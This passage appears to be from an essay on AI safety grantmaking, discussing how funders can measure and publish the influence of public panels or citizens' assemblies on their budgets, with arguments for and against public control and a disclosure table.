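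A funder can measure how much a survey or panel influenced its budget by writing down a planned budget before it sees the results. Suppose the staff plan $5 million for monitoring AI agents, $3 million for interpretability and $2 million for security. After reading the panel's answers, they settle on $4 million, $2 million and $4 million, so they have moved $2 million, or a fifth of the budget, to security.

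News or a persuasive applicant could have caused part of that. A funder with 20 areas could show its staff the panel's ratings for ten of them, chosen at random, and withhold the other ratings until the staff have revised the whole budget. If funding for the ten areas changes by 25% on average and funding for the others by 10%, the ratings probably account for most of the 15-point difference. An estimate from so few areas would be rough, but better than the staff's own impression of what influenced them.

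### Should the public direct the money?

People who favour public control argue that the public bears the risk. If an AI system helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no part in building the system and no say in which safeguards to fund. The argument is stronger when public money is used, because the same people pay for the work. Approval by a small group of foundation staff, many with friends in the companies concerned, seems a poor substitute for the public's consent.

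Sceptics reply that people don't learn how to reduce a risk just by being exposed to it. Surgical patients, for example, don't vote on where the surgeon should cut. A random panel would need weeks to learn why one interpretability method is more promising than another, and a bad choice would harm the people the process is meant to protect.

Supporters can answer that technical choices involve hidden value judgments. A programme officer who funds research on extinction risk instead of fraud has weighed a small chance of enormous harm against a large chance of smaller harm. Supporters also cite research suggesting that a diverse group can outperform a more able individual, though sceptics can reasonably doubt that this applies to assessing research proposals.

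In recent polls, about six in ten American voters think AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. This gives some reason to doubt the sceptics who predict that a panel of ordinary people would cut spending on AI and engineered pandemics. Even if the panel did cut spending, that wouldn't prove it wrong, because the panel is supposed to test whether the current budget is right. If the case for this work is strong, its advocates should be able to persuade a fair share of randomly chosen people who have heard both sides.

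Some facts that a panel needs may be information hazards, meaning they could help someone cause harm. To compare two biosecurity grants properly, for example, a panel might need to know which DNA suppliers fail to screen their orders. Organisers can't safely tell 100 strangers that, and working in secret would defeat much of an assembly's purpose. Supporters reply that the public can weigh bioweapons against cyberattacks without such details, and that most AI safety grants involve nothing dangerous. But if officials decide what is too dangerous to share, they can also keep awkward facts from the panel. An outside reviewer with full access could check what they withheld.

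Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes a division of labour for AI governance that could also work for funding. Xiyue considers citizens' assemblies well suited to stating values and acceptable levels of risk, setting limits on emergency action in advance, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information.

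For a funder, this would mean the public sets the weights for different harms, specialists choose the grants, and a public panel later checks whether the grants followed the weights. The funder could agree on a rule for urgent grants at the start, such as letting the director spend up to 10% of the budget without consultation after a major incident.

This seems the most sensible arrangement for a government institute, provided the public's weights actually constrain the specialists. A private foundation has less of a duty to follow those weights, but it would lose little by publishing how far its grants depart from them. AI companies need outside review most, because their safety spending competes with spending on their own products.

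A funder can test direct public control with a small part of its budget. If a public panel controls 5% of a $100 million budget and its choices do half as much good per dollar as the staff's, the funder loses 2.5% of its impact. That loss is tolerable if the funder learns how an informed public would spend the money, and the panel may well do better than this example assumes. A proportional voting rule would keep a narrow majority from controlling the whole $5 million.

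### What to publish before and after asking

It is most useful for a funder to publish in advance how far the result will bind it. Outsiders can check whether the funder kept a promise such as "We will fund the top three projects unless they fail a legal check", whereas "Your views will inform our strategy" is compatible with almost any outcome, even if nobody reads the answers.

| Before asking | After deciding |
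|---|---|
| The question, the options, the sum and the period | The full results, with the number of answers for each option |
| Who will answer, and how the funder will find them | Who did answer, and which groups are missing |
| The rule for combining answers, including any weights | The result under that rule, and under at least one other |
| Whether the result advises or decides, and the grounds for departing from it | Each departure, with the reason |
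| The funder's own provisional budget, sealed with a third party if publishing it would influence the answers | The provisional budget next to the final one |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | Conflicts declared, and who took no part in which decisions |
| What it will keep secret, and who will check | How many decisions relied on secret information, and the checker's verdict |

Respondents' names may have to stay private, and with a small panel even anonymous answers can identify people. In that case, the funder could publish only totals and let an independent statistician check the individual answers.

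The Survival and Flourishing Fund already publishes much of this. Its 2025 announcement lists the expected and actual sums for each track and includes a table showing which track supported each applicant. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) adds what the recommenders would have funded with a larger budget. Other donors can use that list without repeating the evaluation, and rejected applicants can see how close they came to being funded.

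Funders need to take the most care when explaining why they departed from a panel's advice. If the explanation is "another funder paid for this project in June", panel members can see that their advice was sound but out of date, while "staff judgment" gives them nothing to learn from. Specific reasons can help a panel give better advice next time, and they make its members more likely to serve again.
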